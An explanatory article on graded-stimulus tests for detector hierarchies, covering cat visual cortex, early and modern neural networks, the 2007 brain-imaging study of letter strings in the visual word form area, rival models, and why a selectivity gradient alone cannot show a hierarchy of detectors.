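# Graded-stimulus tests for feature hierarchies in deep networks

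## The claim that networks build complex detectors from simple ones

A graded-stimulus test is a method for studying systems that process an input in successive stages, such as the visual part of the brain or a deep neural network. The experimenter shows the system a series of inputs, each of which shares more structure with a target (such as a written word) than the one before, and measures how strongly each stage responds to each input. When early stages respond about equally to the whole series but late stages respond more strongly as the inputs approach the target, researchers have taken this as a sign that the system builds detectors for complex patterns from detectors for simple ones. The method comes from brain imaging of reading. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, now also apply it to artificial networks.

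The idea under test, a hierarchy of detectors, goes back to the late 1950s. Stating it precisely takes a handful of terms.

### Units, layers and receptive fields

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the products and outputs a single number, its activation. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so a unit is either inactive or active to some degree. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image, the second takes in the activations of the first, and so on. A network with many layers is called deep.

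Suppose a first-layer unit receives input from only a three-by-three patch of a five-by-five-pixel image, where a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. This patch is the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can change its activation. The unit's weights are +1 for the three pixels in the patch's middle column and −0.5 for the six pixels on either side. A bright vertical bar down the middle column gives an activation of 3. A horizontal bar through the centre gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a patch that is bright all over also gives 0 (3 − 3). Selectivity is how much more a unit, a layer or a brain region responds to one class of stimuli than to others, and this unit is very selective for upright bars in the right place. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, repeat the same unit with the same weights at every position, so a bar elsewhere in the image activates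 another copy.

A second-layer unit can then sum the activations of a horizontal-bar unit in the upper part of the image and a vertical-bar unit just below, whose patch overlaps the first by one row. Its receptive field covers both patches, and its best stimulus is a letter T, which gives 5.5. The crossbar and the stem each give 3 alone, but the T gives half a point less than their sum because the top of the stem falls in the upper patch. An upside-down T, which has the same two parts, gives only 1.

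A feature detector is a unit or neuron that responds strongly when a given pattern is present and weakly when it is absent, and whose response the rest of the system uses. In a detector hierarchy, detectors at one stage combine the responses of detectors for simpler patterns at the stage before.

### From cat cortex to image classifiers

Selfridge (1959) proposed an early version of this claim in *Pandemonium*, a machine design for pattern-recognition problems that nobody can adequately specify in advance. Its processing elements, called demons, work at four levels. The lowest level holds the image. Each element at the second level responds to one feature, such as a straight line or a curve. Each element at the third level represents one pattern, such as a letter, and its output grows with the number of that pattern's features present. A final element picks the pattern with the strongest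 output. An R therefore also partly raises the output for P, because the two letters share most of their strokes.

Studies of cats provided physiological evidence for something similar. Cells in the retina have round receptive fields, with a centre that excites the cell and a surround that inhibits it, or the reverse. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) found excitatory and inhibitory areas in the visual cortex too, but arranged quite differently. Their larger follow-up study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), sorted 303 cortical cells into two groups. The 233 "simple" cells had excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, much like the bar unit above, and turning a slit of light by 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced their response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells, named "complex", also required a particular orientation,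 but a slit or edge could excite them almost anywhere in the receptive field.

Hubel and Wiesel suggested how one kind of cell might arise from another. If several cells whose round receptive fields lie along a line all feed one cortical cell, that cell will respond to a slit along the line, as a simple cell does. If several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly shifted fields all feed another cell, that cell will behave like a complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel called these schemes "obviously tentative". A proper test would have meant examining a cortical cell and then, one by one, the cells that feed it, and they judged the available techniques hopelessly inadequate for that. They inferred the wiring from the responses, with some support from anatomy, because cells that prefer the same orientation lie together in columns, where connections between them are plausible.

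They also noticed that complex cells are "in a sense less selective" than the simple cells that supposedly feed them, because complex cells respond to an edge over a range of positions. This point is easily lost in later retellings of the hierarchy. It means that a stage that combines earlier detectors can discard distinctions as well as draw new ones.

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) implemented both operations of this scheme in a network simulated on a computer. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. An S-cell responds to a particular arrangement of features in its receptive field. A C-cell responds when at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells of the same type does, so small shifts of the pattern have little effect on its response. S-cells of one type share their weights across positions, as in later convolutional networks. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer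 until those in the last layer each cover the whole image.

Fukushima used the letter A to illustrate how the network works. One set of early units responds to the pointed top, and other sets respond to the two places where the crossbar meets a leg. A later unit responds only when all three are in roughly the right arrangement and irrelevant features, such as line ends where an A has none, are absent. He presented this as a sketch of what can form and warned that the network need not develop exactly these feature extractors. The simulation itself established only that, after 20 presentations each of the digits 0 to 4 without labels, every digit excited exactly one unit in the last layer and no unit responded to two digits, even when the digits were shifted or somewhat distorted. The network could still succeed with all ten digits, but small changes in the settings or in how he presented the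 patterns then had a critical effect.

Fukushima also conceded that the biological model he had borrowed "does not hold in its original form". Experiments had found complex cells that bypass the simple cells and take input directly from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. He kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information.

Forty years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the same claim in *Zoom In* about detectors that are learned in training rather than designed. They examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network for classifying photographs, unit by unit. By their account, units for lines and rough curves feed units for cleaner curves, which in turn feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Deeper in the network they found a unit for cars whose weights favour wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and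 windows in the upper part. They also traced dog heads through several layers, where separate units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads, and later units respond to either. This last step resembles the proposed step from simple to complex cells. Olah and colleagues labelled their general claims speculative, and the examples come from a small, well-studied part of one network.

### Three claims in one

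The sentence "edge units feed curve units, which feed object units" contains three claims, and the evidence for one may say little about the others:

- (a) Later layers are more selective for complex inputs than earlier layers are.
- (b) Individual units detect parts that a person could name, such as a curve, a wheel or a letter.
- (c) Those units compute their responses from detectors of smaller parts.

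Claim (a) concerns whole layers. An experimenter can test it without knowing what any single unit does, by measuring every layer's responses to simple and complex inputs and seeing whether the difference between them grows with depth. But the experimenter must choose which property of the input to vary. In Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, for example, complex cells come after simple cells, but a test that varied only the position of an edge would find that selectivity falls from the earlier stage to the later one.

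Claim (b) is about single units, and it requires much more than a strong response. A wheel detector should respond to wheels of many sizes and on many backgrounds, stay close to zero for plates and clock faces, and pass on a signal that later layers use. Ordinary photographs make this hard to check because things that occur together in the world also appear together in photographs. For example, a unit that detects fur will look like a dog detector until someone tests it on fur without a dog. Olah and colleagues remark that the field lacks clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with an object. This may partly explain the persistent disagreement over claim (b). Some researchers consider it almost obvious that units are meaningful, while others hold that networks rely mainly on texture and local structure, and that people have been misled before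 by units that look interpretable.

For claim (b), Olah and colleagues combine evidence from the photographs that excite a unit most, artificial stimuli that vary one property at a time, and images that a computer adjusts to make the unit's activation as high as possible. Everything in an adjusted image is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows a cause and not just a correlation. But it does not show everything else that might excite the unit. Even for curves, where their case is strongest, they acknowledge that they may have missed a rare second kind of stimulus.

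Claim (c) is about the connections between units. In a network where each layer takes its input only from the layer before, every later unit trivially computes its response from earlier units. To add anything to this, claim (c) must mean that the earlier units are detectors of the parts and that the weights from them account for the later unit's response. Claim (c) can therefore hold between two neighbouring stages only if claim (b) holds at both.

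The toy network shows how easily (b) can be true without (c). We can replace the second-layer unit with one that takes the pixels directly as input, with a weight of +1 on the six pixels that make up the T and −0.5 on the other nine in the same receptive field. This unit responds with 6 to the T, 3 to either bar alone and 1.5 to the upside-down T, compared with 5.5, 3 and 1 in the two-stage version. Both versions detect the T and respond partially to its parts, but the one-stage version contains no bar detectors.

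To tell such designs apart, experimenters have to examine the connections or interfere with them. They can read the weights, silence the supposed part detectors to see whether the detector of the whole fails, or predict what editing a weight will change and then edit it. A more demanding test is to rebuild the detector from the explanation alone. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for curve units by setting the weights of a small network by hand, and obtained responses close to those of the trained network. Hubel and Wiesel could do nothing comparable in a cat, but every weight in an artificial network can be inspected, which makes claim (c) far more testable there than in any brain.

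Claim (a) could be true even if (b) and (c) are both false. A complex pattern might raise a late layer's activity by slightly exciting many units, none of which corresponds to anything a person could name.

### When the unit is the wrong thing to test

The discussion so far has assumed that each feature a network detects has its own unit. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are units, breaks that assumption. Olah and colleagues found one unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the images that excite it show no subtle property shared by all three. The car unit described above suggests how such mixtures arise, because the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs. They explain this as a way to fit more features into a layer. A feature is then a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination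 of activations across units, and a single unit takes part in several features. A layer of *n* units has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles, and later layers can still separate the car and dog signals as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. For claims (b) and (c), this means that where superposition is common, a unit's failure on a test for wheels is weak evidence about whether the network detects wheels, and a unit that passes may also be responding to other things. How common superposition is in a given network is an empirical question, and the car example is one case.

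### The idea of a graded test

A graded test studies this hierarchy by presenting a series of stimuli and measuring how units respond. For the toy network, the target would be the T, and the series could start with a blank square, add the stem, and end with the complete letter. The vertical-bar unit in the first layer responds equally to the stem and the T, because the same bar fills its patch both times. The second-layer unit responds more to the T. The response therefore depends more on how close the stimulus is to the target in the second layer than in the first, and a graded test is meant to detect that increase.

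The experimenter orders the series by judging which stimuli are closer to the target. An upside-down T has both of the letter's strokes, so it seems closer to the target than a lone stem, yet the second-layer unit responds to it less. The stimuli should also differ in structure and in as little else as possible. If each one is also brighter or larger than the one before, brightness or size alone may explain a rising response.

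Written text suits graded-stimulus tests because the same strokes can form invented characters, strings of real letters or whole words. A 2007 brain-imaging experiment used a series of this kind with human readers. The method was a natural fit for brain imaging because it needs only responses, and a scanner records how strongly a patch of cortex responds but not how its cells are connected.

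## The brain-imaging experiment with six grades of letter strings

In *Hierarchical Coding of Letter Strings in the Ventral Stream*, Vinckier, Dehaene and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of twelve adults while briefly showing them six kinds of letter string. They wanted to know whether the part of the cortex that responds to writing contains successive stages of detectors, from single letters up to large pieces of words.

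That part includes the visual word form area (VWFA), a patch of left occipitotemporal cortex on the underside of the brain, towards the back. In people who can read, it responds more to written words than to shapes such as checkerboards, and it responds similarly to upper and lower case. Its response to print grows as children learn to read. Evidence that skilled reading depends on this part of the cortex comes from patients with pure alexia, who lost the ability to read after brain damage. Until 2007, researchers mostly regarded the VWFA as uniform, although it extends at least 2 centimetres from back to front.

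### The local combination detector model

The experiment tested the local combination detector (LCD) model, which Dehaene and three colleagues had proposed in *The Neural Code for Written Words* (2005). The model applies the idea of a detector hierarchy to print. *Letter order is not coded by open bigrams* lists what neurons respond to at successive levels: local contrasts, oriented bars, pieces of contour, letter shapes in one case, letters in either case, bigrams (pairs of letters), and finally short words and morphemes. Vinckier and colleagues also include quadrigrams, sequences of four letters. Receptive fields grow from level to level, so the highest detectors respond to their fragment almost anywhere in view.

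Writing is too recent an invention for the brain to have evolved special machinery for it. According to the model, reading therefore takes over cortex that serves object recognition, and practice dedicates neurons to the fragments a reader meets often. In English, more neurons should respond to WH or QU than to QH or WU. The experiment depends on this assumption, which lets researchers change how many detectors a string engages by changing how common its fragments are. The proposal came without a computer simulation, as *Deep generative learning of location-invariant visual word recognition* points out, so it gave the direction of each effect but not its size.

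Vinckier and colleagues drew three predictions from the model. Strings that look more like real words should engage more detectors, so the whole region's response should rise with the grade. Detectors for larger fragments should lie further forward, so the rise should be steeper at the front of the region than at the back. The third prediction, which they called more speculative, was that letter, bigram and quadrigram detectors occupy separate strips of cortex, one in front of the other. If so, the response to strings without frequent bigrams, for example, should drop abruptly at the edge of the bigram strip.

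### How the grades differ

Each grade had 320 six-character strings. All the strings used capital letters except the false fonts, which used invented characters. The table shows how common each grade's fragments are in French.

| Grade | Letters | Bigrams | Quadrigrams | Real word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False fonts | none | none | none | no |
| 2. Infrequent letters | rare | rare | rare | no |
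| 3. Frequent letters | frequent | rare | rare | no |
| 4. Frequent bigrams | frequent | frequent | rare | no |
| 5. Frequent quadrigrams | frequent | frequent | frequent | no |
| 6. Real words | frequent | frequent | frequent | yes |

If the LCD model is right, a grade 3 string activates many letter detectors but few others. A grade 4 string activates the letter detectors just as much and adds bigram detectors, and a grade 5 string also adds quadrigram detectors. The total response should rise with each grade, even though every string has six characters. Subtracting the response to one grade from the response to the next should isolate the response of one kind of detector, so the difference between grades 3 and 4 should come from bigram detectors alone.

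To build the strings, Vinckier and colleagues counted how often each letter, bigram and quadrigram occurs in French words, giving common words more weight. Their bigrams included pairs with one letter in between, so CHAT contains CA as well as CH. A program then generated random strings and sorted them by the average log frequency of their fragments. An average above the 55th percentile counted as frequent, and one below the 45th as infrequent. Because these cutoffs apply to averages, a grade 3 string may still contain a common bigram or two.

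The finished sets were close to the ideal. For example, average letter frequency did not differ significantly between grades 3, 4 and 5, nor did average bigram frequency between grades 4 and 5. The fragments in real words were still slightly more frequent than those in grade 5 strings. The false-font strings were grade 2 strings with each letter replaced by an unfamiliar shape that had almost the same number of strokes and angles.

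### Twelve readers and an easy task

The participants were right-handed native speakers of French with an average age of 24. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity, in cubes of tissue (voxels) 3 millimetres wide. The strings appeared in blocks of 20, all of the same grade. Each string appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 200-millisecond gap, so a block lasted 6 seconds. Every participant saw 16 blocks per grade, enough to show all 320 strings in that grade.

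Participants only had to press a button when they saw "######", which appeared in half of the blocks. Vinckier and colleagues chose this easy task and the rapid presentation because they wanted to measure how this cortex codes a string rather than how hard people work on it. In some earlier studies, consonant strings had activated the same cortex more than words did, but only when the task was harder with consonants, as in memory tests. Participants caught 98.9% of the targets, in 498 milliseconds on average, and neither figure depended significantly on the grade.

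### A rise with grade that steepens towards the front

In the left occipitotemporal cortex, the response to the five grades with real letters rose in the predicted order. The standard test, an analysis of variance, compares the differences between grades with how much those differences vary from reader to reader. The ratio of the two, F, should be near 1 if the grade has no effect. Here F(5,55) = 22.4, and a value this large would arise by chance with a probability below 10⁻¹¹. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom. Six grades give 6 − 1 = 5, and twelve readers give 5 × 11 = 55 for estimating the noise.

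This F is inflated because Vinckier and colleagues computed it over voxels they had picked for responding differently to different grades. But the selection did not favour any particular order of the grades, and the first prediction is about the order.

They tested the order with a linear contrast, which multiplies each reader's responses to the five letter grades by evenly spaced weights, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and adds up the products. A positive sum means the response rises with grade. Across the twelve readers, the average sum was 8.2 times its standard error (t(11) = 8.2).

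The individual steps were less even than this figure suggests. Vinckier and colleagues report significant differences for two of the four steps between neighbouring letter grades: from infrequent to frequent letters, and from frequent bigrams to frequent quadrigrams. They do not report one for the step from grade 3 to grade 4, which was supposed to isolate bigram detectors. The overall trend is strong, but the average over the region offers little evidence for bigram detectors in particular.

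To test the second prediction, the researchers measured responses in six small spheres spanning 56 millimetres from back to front along the left fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain. For each sphere, they divided the response to every grade by the response to real words. Grade had no significant effect in the rearmost sphere (p = 0.42), but it did from the second sphere onwards, and the effect grew steadily towards the front. The interaction between region and grade was significant (F(25,275) = 4.78, p < 10⁻¹⁰).

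An interaction of this kind shows only that the pattern of responses changes from place to place. To test the more specific prediction that differences between grades grow from back to front, Vinckier and colleagues combined two linear contrasts, a "functional" one across grades and an "anatomical" one from back to front. In an invented example, grade 2 strings produce 95% of the word response at the back and 45% at the front, while grade 5 strings produce 100% at both. The gap between the grades then grows from 5 to 55 percentage points, and the combined contrast measures that growth, called the selectivity gradient. The gradient was significant (t(11) = 6.5, p < 10⁻⁴) and is the most important result of the experiment.

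From the back of the region to the front, the response to words weakens, and the response to unfamiliar strings weakens even faster, which makes the front more selective. The gradient is therefore not an artefact of dividing by a response to words that grows towards the front.

### No sign of separate strips

The third prediction was that bigram detectors would begin at a sharp boundary, so the response to strings with rare bigrams would stay level up to that boundary and then drop. A straight line fits such a pattern badly, so Vinckier and colleagues looked for bends by adding quadratic and cubic trends. The changes were smooth and close to linear, with no significant quadratic or cubic trend either from back to front or from grade to grade.

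A smooth gradient fits the first two predictions, which concern only the slope across grades and how it changes with position. It neither supports the strips nor rules them out. The 2005 proposal placed letter, bigram and quadrigram detectors only about 8 millimetres apart, less than the width of three voxels, and averaging over twelve differently shaped brains blurs any boundary further. Different detectors might also share a voxel, in proportions that change gradually towards the front. *The reading brain*, a review from 2026, still treats it as an open question whether the VWFA has distinct subregions or a gradient.

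### False fonts, pseudowords and the right hemisphere

False fonts contain no letters and should have produced the weakest response, but the left occipitotemporal cortex responded to them about as strongly as to grades 2 and 3. Vinckier and colleagues offer several explanations. Invented characters can never match real letters as closely as real letters match each other. The unfamiliar shapes may also have attracted attention, or participants may have needed more attention to tell them from the target. Finally, false fonts strongly activated the neighbouring lingual gyrus, for unknown reasons, and some of that signal may have spilled over into the occipitotemporal measurements.

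These explanations are all plausible, but Vinckier and colleagues thought of them after seeing the data. They also left the false fonts out of the linear contrasts, so the gradient is based on five grades instead of six. Those five grades provide evidence about common versus rare letters and combinations, but the most basic comparison in the series, between letters and non-letters, came out against the prediction.

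At the other end of the series, responses to grade 5 strings and real words did not differ significantly. Most grade 5 strings were pseudowords, which a French reader can pronounce but which have no meaning. The real words had slightly higher fragment frequencies, which should, if anything, have raised the response to them. Vinckier and colleagues conclude that the region responds to regular spelling and not to whether a string is a word. The result is consistent with detectors for fragments of up to four letters but gives no evidence for the whole-word detectors that the LCD model allows for at the top of its hierarchy.

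The right hemisphere served as a control because it received the same strings. False fonts produced the strongest response there, and the five letter grades did not differ significantly in the region as a whole. In the spheres along the right fusiform gyrus, the response rose somewhat overall across the letter grades, but the rise was smaller than on the left and did not steepen significantly towards the front (p = 0.15). If a purely visual difference between the grades, such as the amount of ink, had caused the gradient on the left, it would probably have caused a similar one on the right. The two hemispheres began to differ at about the third sphere from the back, which Vinckier and colleagues suggest is roughly where information from both halves of the visual field converges in the left hemisphere.

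### Other ways for a string to resemble a word

Vinckier and colleagues call the LCD model speculative and say their results are compatible with it but don't unambiguously demonstrate it. They write that by varying letters, bigrams and quadrigrams, they may have "incidentally hit upon" some other similarity to real words that drives the response.

Other differences between the grades might explain the VWFA's response. Grade 5 strings are easier to pronounce than grade 2 strings, they resemble more existing words, and many contain French roots. Parts of the left hemisphere involved in language responded to grade 5 strings and words but hardly to anything else, which Vinckier and colleagues take as a sign that readers at least tried to find a meaning. Signals from those areas could have travelled back to the VWFA and raised its response. The fast presentation and easy task make this feedback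 less likely but do not rule it out.

A smaller gradient also appeared in Broca's area, a frontal region best known for its role in speech. Its inner part responded similarly to all six grades, while its outer part responded mainly to pseudowords and words. The LCD model describes visual cortex and does not predict a hierarchy of letter detectors in Broca's area. Vinckier and colleagues suggest that orderly connections with the VWFA might explain the gradient. If so, a selectivity gradient found in one region can originate in another.

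### Do bigrams matter?

Binder and colleagues had published a simpler version of the experiment a year earlier, in *Tuning of the Human Left Fusiform Gyrus to Sublexical Orthographic Structure* (2006). According to Vinckier and colleagues, it used letter strings with four levels of bigram frequency and took into account where in a word each bigram usually occurs. Activity at the usual location of the VWFA rose steadily with bigram frequency, but only in the left hemisphere. Strings with common bigrams also tend to have common letters and quadrigrams, and the study did not separate the effects of the three. It also found no difference between the front and back of the region.

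Priming gives more specific evidence. A patch of cortex responds differently, usually less strongly, to a stimulus that follows one it encodes as similar. In a 2004 study that Vinckier and colleagues describe, Dehaene and others showed the first stimulus, the prime, too briefly for people to notice. At the rearmost of three locations, priming required the same letters in the same places. About 8 millimetres further forward, it still occurred when the letters shifted by one position, and another 8 millimetres forward, it was weaker for anagrams such as "range" and "anger". This is close to the sequence of stages in the LCD model, although sensitivity to letter order could come from bigrams or longer sequences.

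In *Evidence for hierarchical representations of written and spoken words*, Banerjee, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern when they reanalysed a much larger set of existing scans, from 99 people who read Dutch sentences and scrambled word lists one word at a time. The rarer a word's rarest bigram, the stronger the response at the back of the occipital lobe in both hemispheres. The average and highest bigram frequencies in a word showed no such relation. The VWFA, further forward, responded more strongly to rarer words. Banerjee and colleagues see these results as support for a hierarchy with word parts at the back and whole words in front.

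The order agrees with the LCD model, but the sign is the opposite of what Vinckier and Binder found. Vinckier and colleagues assumed that common bigrams have more detectors and so produce more activity, and they counted a stronger response to common bigrams as evidence for a bigram stage. Banerjee and colleagues count a weaker response as evidence because they assume that the brain responds less to familiar patterns, though they acknowledge that the neuronal basis for this is unclear. Both effects could be real, since the earlier studies compared mostly meaningless strings and the later one only real words. But unless a theory predicts the sign in advance, almost any effect of bigram frequency will seem to confirm it.

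The locations do not match well either. The bigram effect in the Dutch data lies about 3.5 centimetres behind the place the LCD model proposed for bigrams, close to the sphere where Vinckier and colleagues found no effect of grade. Rare bigrams tend to occur in rare words, and Banerjee and colleagues note that this overlap may explain some of the other areas that appeared in their bigram analysis.

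### Jumbled words without bigram detectors

People can often read jumbled words. Bigram detectors offered one explanation, because a word keeps many of its letter pairs when two neighbouring letters swap places. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, tried to explain this ability without bigram detectors. They first measured how quickly people find one odd letter among 15 copies of another. Letters that look alike take longer to tell apart, so the search times gave a measure of visual distance. They used these distances to derive ten simulated neurons, each with a fixed response to every letter.

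A simulated neuron's response to a pair of letters AB is a weighted sum of its responses to the two letters:

r(AB) = w₁·r(A) + w₂·r(B)

Suppose a neuron responds with 3 to A and 1 to T. If both letters of a string have a weight of 0.5, the neuron responds with 2 to both AT and TA. If the first letter has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, it responds with 2.2 to AT and 1.8 to TA. Letter order then affects the response even though no neuron is tuned to a pair of letters.

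Agrawal and colleagues fitted the model's weights to 1,176 searches among 49 letter pairs. The model's distances correlated with the measured ones at r = 0.85, and the consistency of the data limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.90. If the brain had special detectors for common bigrams, a model without them should make larger errors on those bigrams, but the average error was 0.10 for the 20 pairs of most frequent bigrams and 0.11 for the 20 pairs of least frequent ones.

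With newly fitted weights, the same kind of model accounted for how long people take to reject a non-word. People take longer to reject PENICL than EPNCIL because PENICL looks more like PENCIL. On data from participants not used to fit the model, its predictions correlated with response times at 0.56, compared with 0.35 for a model based on word, bigram and letter frequencies. Much of what bigram detectors were meant to explain therefore does not require them. They may still exist, because visual search may draw on stages before letters combine, and Agrawal and colleagues allow for combination detectors at later stages, where letters have to activate syllables.

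Agrawal and colleagues also scanned 17 people who had to decide whether strings were words. Of the regions they examined, only the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects, had activity patterns that correlated with the visual distances between strings, and only weakly (r = 0.16). The VWFA responded more strongly the longer a decision took, and more to non-words than to words. They propose that the lateral occipital cortex codes the letters and that the VWFA compares the result with stored words. If so, the gradient found in 2007 might reflect how closely a string resembles known words, without any bigram or quadrigram detectors.

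Electrodes inside the skull avoid much of the blurring in fMRI and show when responses occur. Agrawal and colleagues cite several such recordings showing a progression from letters to words along the occipitotemporal cortex. This supports the order of stages that both their account and the LCD model propose, but it doesn't establish how the earlier stage codes combinations of letters.

### A peak at intermediate word-likeness

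*A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, a 2012 survey of brain-imaging studies of language, pointed out that the response near the VWFA rises as strings become more word-like but is lower for familiar words than for pseudowords. The LCD model's detectors, which are tuned to common letter combinations, explain the rise but not the lower response to familiar words.

In *The lexical categorization model*, Gagl, Richlan and colleagues (2022) explained both by supposing that the region sorts strings into words and non-words, and that its response reflects how difficult the sorting is. They measured word-likeness as the average number of letters one would have to change to turn a string into each of its 20 closest words. This average is between 1 and 2 for most five-letter German nouns and around 3 for strings of consonants. Strings at either extreme are easy to classify, but words and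 pseudowords overlap in the middle of the range, where word-likeness alone cannot tell them apart.

The model quantifies this difficulty as entropy, the amount of information still missing. If half of the strings at a given level of word-likeness are words, the entropy is 1 bit, its maximum. If 90% are words, it is about 0.47 bits, and if all are, it is zero. The predicted response therefore rises with word-likeness up to a peak and then falls.

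In simulations, the model reproduced all nine published effects that Gagl and colleagues tried. These included the rise with bigram frequency in Binder's study and the rise from grade 2 to grade 5 in Vinckier's, with matched real words at the same level as grade 5. Their version of the LCD model reproduced fewer than six. But they had to program most of the rival theories themselves, and a proponent of one might have programmed it differently.

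Gagl and colleagues' own three fMRI studies were a stronger test. In the first, with 15 participants, activity in the left occipitotemporal cortex rose with the predicted difficulty, and no other part of the brain showed this relation. In the second, with 39, words and pseudowords were equally word-like, and the region responded to them about equally, as the model implied. For the third, with 35, they chose strings for which the model reversed the usual order, predicting the strongest response to consonant strings, then words, then pseudowords. Activity in a nearby cluster again followed the predictions, among words and among non-words separately. They compared the theories at a location chosen because their own model succeeded there, which favours that model. However, a whole-brain search in the third study found no part of this region where activity followed the predictions of either of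 the two main rivals.

If Gagl and colleagues are right, the 2007 letter strings covered only the rising side of the curve. From grade 2 to grade 5, the strings become less obviously non-words and so harder to classify, and both theories predict a rising response. The theories' predictions differ most for very common words, which consist of familiar fragments but are easy to classify. In the Dutch data that Banerjee and colleagues analysed, the VWFA responded less to common words than to rare ones. The LCD model can explain this only with an additional assumption, for example that neurons respond less to frequently seen stimuli.

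## What a selectivity gradient can confirm or refute

Gagl and colleagues' model reproduces the rise from grade to grade without the fragment detectors that Vinckier and colleagues proposed. The same ambiguity arises in artificial networks, where an experimenter can record every activation exactly, so a sharper scanner would not be enough to resolve it. The ambiguity comes from the design of the test, as a small calculation shows.

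### Measuring the gradient in a network

In a network, layers take the place of positions along the cortex, and a blank image takes the place of rest. Let r(l,k) be the mean activation of layer l, averaged over its units and over all strings of grade k, minus its mean activation for a blank image. Dividing by the response to the top grade, K, gives the ratio that Vinckier and colleagues used:

R(l,k) = r(l,k) / r(l,K)

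The ratio is 1 if grade k excites the layer as much as the top grade does, and 0 if it excites the layer no more than a blank image. The division makes layers comparable even when one is ten times as active as another.

The slope of the ratio over the grades measures how selective a layer is. With four grades, the best-fitting straight line has the slope

b(l) = [−1.5·R(l,1) − 0.5·R(l,2) + 0.5·R(l,3) + 1.5·R(l,4)] / 5

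where 5 is the sum of the squared weights. A slope of 0.1 means that the ratio rises by about 0.1 per grade. The network has a selectivity gradient if b(l) grows from early to late layers. To check that the growth is reliable, experimenters can train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and compare the average growth with its standard error. The copies then play the part that the twelve readers played in 2007.

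### Two networks with the same gradient

Two hypothetical networks each receive four grades of stimuli: false fonts, frequent letters, frequent bigrams and frequent quadrigrams. A blank image produces no activity in either network.

Network A is a detector hierarchy. Each unit detects strokes, letters, bigrams or quadrigrams, and its activation is 1 if the string contains frequent patterns of that kind and 0 otherwise. The four kinds make up 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 of the units in an early layer, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the units in a late layer. A false font activates only the stroke units, so the mean activation is 0.7 in the early layer and 0.1 in the late layer. Frequent letters also activate the letter units, which raises the means to 0.9 and 0.3.

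Network B has no detectors for combinations of letters. Its responses depend on a single score for how closely a string resembles the words in its training set: 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 1 for the four grades. Each unit's response is this score raised to the power 0.5 in the early layer and 3 in the late layer. This compresses the differences between grades in the early layer and stretches them in the late one. Strings of frequent letters, which score 0.7, produce a response of 0.7^0.5 = 0.84 in the early layer and 0.7^3 = 0.34 in the late layer.

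| Layer | False font | Frequent letters | Frequent bigrams | Frequent quadrigrams | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B, early | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| A, late | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| B, late | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

In both networks, the slope roughly triples from the early layer to the late one, so an experimenter who saw only these means would report the same gradient for both.

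A network has no scanner noise, so the experimenter could in principle tell 0.84 from 0.90, but neither theory predicts these exact values in advance. Some set of detector shares will fit any profile that never falls from one grade to the next, because the share of bigram units, for example, is the rise from the second grade to the third. Network B can also match Network A exactly if its scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, its late layer outputs them unchanged, and its early layer applies a curve that levels off at 1.

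Most published theories of the VWFA have left even more unspecified. *Investigating lexical categorization in reading based on joint diagnostic and training approaches* points out that, with a few exceptions, they were verbal descriptions without an explicit implementation. Gagl and colleagues programmed several of them, including one in which the region's response reflects errors in the brain's predictions about the next word. That theory matched all nine published effects, as did their own model. The nine effects therefore could not distinguish between the two, which is why the study with specially chosen strings mattered.

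### From the gradient to the three claims

Written out, the argument from a gradient to a detector hierarchy has two premises:

1. If a network contains a detector hierarchy, with more detectors for large fragments in its later layers, then the slope grows with depth.
2. The slope grows with depth.

The two premises do not show that the network contains a detector hierarchy, because both can be true of Network B. A gradient makes a hierarchy more probable only if a gradient would be less likely without one. Suppose a network is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and a gradient appears in 90% of A-type networks and 85% of B-type ones. Finding a gradient then raises the probability of type A from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%.

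The gradient directly measures whether later layers are more selective for complex inputs, so claim (a) needs no such inference. The measurement applies only to the property the experimenter varied and the strings the network saw.

Averaging over a layer's units hides whether individual units detect nameable parts, which is claim (b). A late layer's mean response to frequent letters is 0.30 in Network A because 30% of its units are fully active, and 0.34 in Network B because every unit has an activation of 0.34. Recordings from single units would distinguish these two cases, but they would not establish claim (b), since a unit that responds to a common bigram may also respond to unrelated things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks (2024)* notes that neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity and interpretability researchers call it polysemanticity.

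Claim (c), that the detectors work by combining simpler detectors, is about the weights between layers, and the means of two layers contain no information about those weights. Even if the late layer contains bigram detectors, they might compute their responses directly from strokes, without letter detectors in between, like the one-stage detector for the letter T.

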